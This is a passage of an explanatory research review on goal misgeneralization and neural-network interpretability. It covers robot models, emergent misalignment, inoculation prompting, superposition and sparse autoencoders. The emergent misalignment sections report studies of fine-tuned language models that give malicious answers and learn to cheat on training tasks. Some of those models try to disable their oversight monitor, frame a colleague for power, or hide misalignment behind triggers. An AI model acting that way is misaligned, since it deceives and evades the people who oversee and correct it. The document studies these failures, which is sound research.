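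In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the robot model π0.5 in 381 trials after changing the scene or the instruction. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, did roughly what the change required in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. In nine trials, they swapped the positions of objects and also shifted the target by 10 centimetres. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the shift but went for the wrong object. This closely resembles the behaviour of a CoinRun agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin.

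Fang and colleagues think the failure occurs because the familiar scene overrides the instruction, while Chen and colleagues think the instruction calls up a memorized movement. Both can be right, because in most of the training tasks either the scene or the instruction was enough to identify the task, and a model could rely on either. One group of tasks all shared a single scene, so the scene didn't help identify the task. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at only 10% of the tasks in that group, compared with at least 83% in each of the other groups.

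The phenomenon therefore replicated in robot-control models, though the evidence comes mainly from models fine-tuned on one family of simulated tasks. There is also some evidence about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to choose its actions with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials. But it never completed the other task, and the replacement also changed the visual information, so the experiment doesn't isolate a stored goal. Langosco and colleagues made no comparable intervention in CoinRun, so there is no small-agent result to compare this one with.

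No similar test seems to exist for vision-language models that answer questions about images instead of moving a robot. Fang and colleagues point out that researchers have long known such models can rely on one kind of input and neglect the other, but that alone doesn't amount to pursuing a wrong goal.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or recommending dangerous medical treatments. The researchers called this generalization emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.

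*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code in reply to users who had asked for it for educational purposes. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models can become broadly misaligned without training on insecure code. GPT-4o did so after training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for inaccurate answers, although it received only scores, not examples of bad answers to copy.

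These experimenters deliberately made their models misaligned. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that broad misalignment can also follow when a model learns to cheat on its tasks in Anthropic's production training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the tests from that work: whether a model tries to disable the system monitoring it, and whether it tries to frame a colleague to gain more power over company resources. After further training on human preferences, the model was still misaligned in some contexts.

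Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues studied it on real coding tasks, they found none, although the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

### A wrong goal, a wrong reward or a changed persona?

Emergent misalignment mostly begins with a bad training signal. One experiment trained a model on insecure code, and another used a misspecified reward that reinforced cheating. By the standard used here, neither repeats the CoinRun result, in which an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

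On the other hand, nobody rewarded the models for praising Nazis. The bad training signal explains the insecure code but not the spread to other misbehaviour, which is a failure of generalization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a goal can be both misspecified and misgeneralized, and treats reward tampering as a kind of misgeneralization.

The best argument for counting it comes from an experiment with harmless data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Every training example would have been correct if a developer had wanted an assistant with eccentric tastes. Still, it is hard to name a proxy goal that would lead a model both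 to like bad recorder music and to wish people harm.

A third explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding this feature to the original model produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models, where adding a single feature caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned.

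Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences largely shared a few directions across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

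That is good evidence that the structure exists before the bad training and can cause misalignment. It is weaker evidence that bad training normally works through that structure, because the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The misalignment may have failed to spread only because the model hadn't learned that behaviour. Nadaf also tested only one model.

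Tagade and colleagues doubt that the models adopt a coherent evil character. When they asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many inconsistent answers, often without naming their real developer. They argue that the training destabilizes the model's good character instead of installing a bad one. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, describing itself normally until they asked it to reply in the format of a Python string. The two views are partly compatible, since a model could be confused about its name and still draw on villainous behaviour it has learned.

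Emergent misalignment usually starts with a bad training signal and most plausibly spreads through a change of persona. Neither was seen in small game agents. A CoinRun agent isn't trained on text about villains, so it has no such persona to adopt, and the maze experiments gave no reason to expect that training a language model on bad code would lead it to praise dictators. Emergent misalignment is therefore better treated as a separate discovery than as a replication of the game-agent findings.

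### More varied training data

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels did much to correct the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training worked in that game. The same approach works in foundation models if the added examples separate the intended lesson from the proxy.

Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with extra questions about real inventions, paired with correct answers. The retrained model denied fewer true facts and still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the original 250 corrections also helped.

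Chen and colleagues compared the effects of more data and more relevant data in robots. When they used all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success after a change that called for a different action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on ordinary tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained on each matching pair together. On a real robot arm, with the total held at 400 demonstrations, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 out of 40 attempts to 35. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that, in general, more robot data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

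The variation must also be visible in the model's input. When Chen and colleagues mirrored some scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the camera image looked much the same. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the model was now trained to make different movements in response to similar images, with no way to determine which movement was correct.

The remedy for this kind of failure replicated, although nobody has shown that 2% is enough. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the answers only after their models had learned to pick A, so their experiment doesn't show whether shuffling the answers to a few questions during the original training would have prevented the habit.

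Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless data can hide the misalignment from the usual tests. After they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to format answers as Python strings, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.

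In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on harmless data afterwards reduced misaligned answers more than mixing it into the harmful data. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time with the Python prompt, still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

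Unlike a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, which directly contradicts "run right", a harmless recipe for soup doesn't contradict "be malicious when fish comes up". If anything, it teaches the model to limit the malice to fish. Variety can even make things worse. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, the model became more broadly misaligned.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

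Language models understand instructions, so developers can use inoculation prompting, which isn't available with game agents. In the training examples, they tell the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, when the instruction was removed, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They explain that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. Similarly, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes.

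Inoculation depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. A CoinRun agent takes no instructions and hasn't learned what "run to the right" means.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on two problems that resemble CoinRun more closely. In one, the team trained Llama 3 8B to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews. The ratings were genuine, but the team selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had high ratings and the others had low ones. The test set reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered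 most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading pattern.

In the other, Gemma 2B learned from mathematics problems in which the user had always proposed a correct solution, and it came to agree with users who were wrong. Most instructions saying that the user was right reduced this tendency, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

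To write such an instruction, a developer must suspect what the model might wrongly learn, just as someone has to think of moving the coin. In the restaurant experiment, instructions that named the wrong topic did much worse. But a rough description can be enough. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger by mentioning only "an unusual token". Inoculation also needs no new examples, which helps when examples that contradict the proxy are hard to collect.

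Its main weakness is that the instruction can itself become a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant. Some of its answers were misaligned, although the same prompts had no such effect on the original model. The educational framing had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained with it still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they worded the test questions like the training requests.

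The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where models usually learn from their own answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

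## Neurons with several meanings in game agents and toy networks

Most of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, came from image classifiers rather than games. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

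Such neurons make it hard to explain a network by tracing its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features over many neurons to fit in more features than they have neurons, and called this superposition. Two years later, a study demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on made-up data.

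Neither discovery involved a game. Work on game agents contributed something else, which was evidence about when a network develops readable features at all.

### How two features can share one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The input x holds n features, most of them zero at any moment. The network squeezes them into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs the input as

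x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the experimenters set as more important.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose that each feature is either on (1) or off (0), that each is on 5% of the time independently of the other, and that b is zero. The network can give the first feature a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1:

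| Features on | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

If the two features share a dimension, the network makes an error only when both are on and cancel out, so the expected error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. If the network instead keeps the first feature and drops the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is on, so the expected error is 0.05, about ten times as high. Always guessing the second feature's average value would reduce that only to 0.0475.

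The ReLU is essential. Without it, the first feature alone would produce the output (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), and the expected error of sharing would be 0.1, twice that of dropping a feature. With the ReLU and a zero offset, if each feature is on with probability p, the expected error is 2p² for sharing and p for dropping, so sharing is better only when the features are rare enough that p is below one half.

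Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger versions. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active represented only the five most important and gave each its own dimension. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity levels, and at other levels it arranged features as triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. It tended to jump between arrangements instead of changing gradually.

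These networks prove that superposition can happen and show why it would benefit a network. They provide little evidence about how common it is, because the experimenters chose how many features there were and how rarely each occurred. The experimenters thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to the toy model.

### Several meanings without superposition

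A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without it. People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably despite this difference.

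A neuron can have several meanings because the features point in directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, a and b, and the neurons compute a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. Half the sum of the two activations is exactly a, and half their difference is exactly b. No such simple recovery exists when there are more features than dimensions.

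Chance is another cause. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report on a network much like that of Elhage and colleagues, considers a layer with more neurons than features. At the start of training, the weights are random, and each feature happens to be most strongly linked to some neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows that training can strengthen that link until the neuron represents the feature alone. If two features start out with the same neuron but opposite signs, the neuron can end up representing both. With n features and m neurons, any given pair shares a neuron with probability 1/m and has opposite signs half the time, so the expected number of such pairs is

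n(n − 1) / 4m

or about 2.5 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons. The experiments roughly matched this trend. However, the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron cost nothing, and the training included a penalty that pushed each feature onto a single neuron. A reader of the report predicted that the effect would shrink greatly if features sometimes occurred together.

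The remedy depends on why features share a neuron. Giving a network as many neurons as features would remove the need for superposition, but accidental sharing would persist until the number of neurons approached the square of the number of features. However, a small change to the network might undo accidental sharing. The report suggests copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training briefly, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

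Finally, a neuron may have one meaning that people fail to recognize. A CoinRun neuron that responded to both saws and enemies would look polysemantic to someone who hadn't noticed that both kill the player.

### When readable features appear in CoinRun

In 2020, interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps and searched it for readable features. They ran a few thousand frames through the network, combined each layer's channels (its pattern detectors) into a smaller set of directions, and looked at the patches of screen that activated each direction most strongly. In the third of the five convolutional layers, they found directions for coins, saws, enemies moving left, and the edges of boxes and platforms. The earlier layers mostly seemed to detect memorized arrangements of colour, and the later ones combined objects in ways the researchers couldn't decipher.

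The readable layer corresponded to what CoinRun randomizes, which is the arrangement of objects in each level. The artwork contains only a handful of visual patterns, and the rules never change. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop readable features at some level of abstraction if its training varies enough at that level, and not otherwise. Without that variety, a network can memorize what it sees in training instead of learning features that work elsewhere. A feature must also help with the task, so variety alone isn't enough.

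To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the agent's value estimate made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed (average) | Features judged readable (average) | Range of the four ratings |
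|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so those trained on few levels were memorizing them. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, as if it had learned how many steps remained. The features it used to make this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. Most of the increase in readability came between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels, the range in which the agents also became reliable on new levels.

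The scoring was subjective. For the same agent, trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The blinding was also imperfect, because a smooth value estimate revealed that an agent had trained on few levels. The researchers also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. They called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the lowest rating for agents trained on 30,000 levels or more was 70%, well above the highest for those trained on 3,000 or fewer, and these flaws alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

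The experiment is weaker evidence for the more interesting part of the hypothesis, that variety must occur at the same level of abstraction as the features. Testing that would require varying the artwork or the rules separately from the layout. The team did retrain the agent with randomly generated artwork, but they still couldn't get useful results from generating images to excite a neuron. This technique had worked on InceptionV1, but in CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They concluded that varied artwork may not help if an agent can still win by recognizing a few small patterns of pixels.

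Architecture also mattered. The team had simplified a standard network to make it easier to read, and the most important change seemed to be reducing the convolutional layers from 12 to five. This concentrated the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them across several and mixing them with less readable features. Foundation models train on far more varied data than a CoinRun agent, which should favour readable features if the hypothesis is right, but their developers don't simplify the architecture for this purpose.

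An unreadable feature may detect one thing that nobody has a name for, so it isn't necessarily polysemantic. The CoinRun agent did have features with several meanings. The direction that detected coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the rest of the network could in principle distinguish the two by position. This kind of sharing does the agent little harm, but it depends on a fixed screen layout, which ordinary text doesn't have.

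### Board games with an answer key

Researchers now usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder. Given a list of activations x, it learns a large set of directions dᵢ and approximates x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant and the strengths fᵢ(x) are never negative. Training penalizes both the error of the approximation and, in the standard version, the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. In the earlier example with one dimension, a successful autoencoder would learn the two directions +1 and −1 and assign one to each feature. It still couldn't recover the features when both were on, because the network itself had lost that information.

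No one has a list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to know whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using networks that predict moves in chess and Othello. These networks are given only the list of moves, but earlier work had shown that probes could read the position of the pieces from their activations. The researchers could therefore check the autoencoder's features against the actual board, using 768 facts in chess, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 in Othello.

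These networks are transformers trained, like language models, to predict the next move or character. They receive no reward for winning, so they aren't small game agents in the usual sense. The 25-million-parameter Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess network was trained on 16 million games between people.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage finds the single feature that best detects each fact g in the answer key G, and averages the results:

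coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(fᵢ, g)

F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it detects. Reconstruction instead tests whether all the features with a precision of at least 0.95 can together recover the board. The best scores were:

| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
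| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for untrained networks suggest that the autoencoders were finding something the networks had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the features were often narrower than the facts about the board. Suppose one feature detects half the boards with a knight on f3 and a second detects the other half, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, although together they identify the knight perfectly.

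The probes did better, but they had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers. An autoencoder has to find the features without labels, as researchers must when they don't know what a model represents. Still, the probes' results show that the information was available in a simple form and that the autoencoders didn't isolate all of it.

Results also depend on the details of the method. In an earlier attempt on a less accurate Othello network, an autoencoder found good detectors for only 9 of the 180 facts that probes could read. Changing its design and applying it to earlier layers raised this to 33. Karvonen and colleagues found that doubling the number of features improved coverage and reconstruction, which are measured against known facts about the board, but made no difference to the standard scores. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) later adopted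 the same chess facts and coverage score.

A low score may result from a poor choice of the game concepts used to judge features. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to explain each feature of a six-layer network for 6-by-6 Othello with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. The features came from sparse autoencoders and from transcoders, which break down a layer's computation in a similar way. Trees almost perfectly explained 58.1% of transcoder features in the first layer and 1.8% in the last. For autoencoder features, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%.

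Poor approximation can't explain much of this decline, because the network predicted legal moves almost as well when Zhang substituted the approximations for its own activations. Zhang concluded that the main obstacle was the list of questions, which lacked suitable descriptions for 13–20% of the features. The deeper features may be mixtures of concepts, or single concepts that the list left out. When Zhang altered selected features, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so at least some of the readable features affected the network's predictions.

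*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders, judging them better than probes at separating features that combine with one another. This is a different test from recovering a known list of facts. The paper also found that early layers of an Othello network represented fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers tracked changes in the discs.

Autoencoder features can also help with a practical task. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal Othello moves, without training on examples of them, by measuring how far a network's activations shifted between moves. Their method ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time using the raw activations and about 75% of the time using features from the best of eight types of autoencoder, compared with 50% by chance. The gain was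 modest and appeared with only some of the eight types.

### Few live features in Ms. Pac-Man

Little of this work concerns agents that learned from reward. For the student project *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 small networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Each had fewer than 880,000 parameters and estimated the future score for each of nine joystick positions. DuPlessie then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on a 512-neuron layer of each network, allowing 50 features to be active at a time.

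About 70% to 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 networks, fewer than 512 features were live, or less than one per neuron. A network with fewer features than neurons doesn't need superposition. DuPlessie (2025) therefore asked, in the student conference slides *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, whether game agents might have "a strong bias against superposition". The slides list this as an open question, along with whether the game needs only about 400 features and whether autoencoders simply work less well on such networks. The later paper includes no argument for the bias.

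The evidence for it is slight. The number of live features depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, and autoencoders produce dead features for other reasons. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 50–95% of features go unused in many networks, especially those for vision and biology. It traces this to a few dimensions that have large values for every input, which can keep most features inactive from the start of training. Subtracting the average activation first removes this cause. DuPlessie's autoencoders subtracted a learned offset, which could eventually have the same effect but may learn too slowly when the outliers are severe.

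Game agents may also leave much of their capacity unused. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that researchers could leave out 80–90% of the connections in such networks with little loss of performance. If the activations of a 512-neuron layer vary along only 300 dimensions, 400 features in it would still be in superposition, so a layer can have fewer live features than neurons and still use superposition.

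DuPlessie also found that networks with an intermediate number of live features tended to score best. The fitted curve explained about a third of the variation in scores (p = 0.015), but the result comes from 24 networks playing one game and doesn't distinguish between the three explanations.

The autoencoder's features varied in how specific they were. One was active mostly when the player was leaving the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up, and it discouraged moves back down or to the right. Another steered the player up and right towards a power-up in some frames, and in others kept the player moving right, possibly to catch a ghost. The autoencoder had well over a thousand dead features, so a shortage of features can't explain why it failed to separate these two uses.

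Shrinking the 512-neuron layer would be a better test. If agents with 200 neurons in that layer played as well and still had about 400 distinct features, they would have to be using superposition. If the number of features fell with the number of neurons, a bias against superposition would become more plausible, provided the autoencoders weren't missing features.

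## Neurons with several meanings in language and multimodal models

Researchers still don't know whether game agents use superposition, but for several years much of the field assumed that language models do. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. These neurons read from the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. When a neuron fires, it adds one fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron can therefore have several meanings because it fires on unrelated inputs or because the direction it adds represents unrelated things.

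### What the neurons respond to

Early attempts to explain these neurons went badly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Cammarata, who started that project, reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Also in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

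Both results show that the neurons were hard to explain, but a neuron can be hard to explain without having several meanings. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, attributes the difficulty to the tools. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B looked at neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. They suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many odd combinations arise because a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

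*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study by the same company, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. For each neuron examined, the study traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output. Most had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fired.

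Inputs that look unrelated can also call for the same output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

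These favourable results depend partly on ignoring weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly in either direction. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks to zero increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction of the larger model would therefore involve many more neurons, even if each were easy to describe.

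Other researchers doubt that readable neurons will advance the field much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both sides could be right, because labeling every neuron wouldn't explain how millions of them work together.

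Neurons in language models, like those in image classifiers, fire on inputs that seem unrelated. But at the activation strengths that matter most for the output, the majority seem to have one main function.

### Is superposition the cause?

Nobody has demonstrated superposition in the neurons of a large language model the way Elhage and colleagues did in toy networks, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to count.

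The original example from image recognition has also become weaker. Cammarata, who had worked on the 2020 study of InceptionV1, re-examined the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The 2020 study had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later recovery. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

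Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none of the original's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained interpretable. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car instead of one.

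The toy networks instead responded to a shortage of dimensions by packing unrelated features together. The difference may come from the data. Elhage and colleagues mostly used features that occurred independently, so the networks had no broader category like "car" to represent instead. Real images and text contain many such categories. Still, Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a result about an image classifier doesn't show that the same is true of language models.

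In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the stream needs compression much more. This fits the new findings about neurons. All the layers write to the same stream, and together they have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons add something different, the stream must carry more features than it has dimensions, no matter how readable each neuron is.

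Superposition is plausible in the residual stream, but whether it causes polysemantic neurons is untested. The usual evidence is that some neurons fire on a strange mixture of inputs, which would look much the same if the cause were branching meanings or poor interpretability tools.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model

If the stream is in superposition, researchers need a way to separate its features, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 500 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, and recorded the residual stream at layer 12 as a list x of 2,304 numbers for each token.

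The part of the autoencoder called the encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, here 73,728 of them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

As with the board-game networks, the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus each feature's direction times its strength. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

A larger λ gives more weight to the penalty on feature strengths, which leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest features for each token. Korznikov and colleagues tried limits from 80 to 320, and each training run took about 12 hours on one GPU.

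At this point the features are only numbered directions. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test whether that description predicts where the feature will be active in other text. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, they change its strength from zⱼ to some new value zⱼ′ and let the model continue with

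x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. Adding only the difference leaves the rest of x intact, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Anthropic made the method popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a one-layer model and found features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among others. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using as many as 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the method could find directions with a recognizable meaning and a real effect in a large model. It didn't show that the autoencoder had found most of the model's features or divided them correctly.

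### Features that split, disappear or change with the seed

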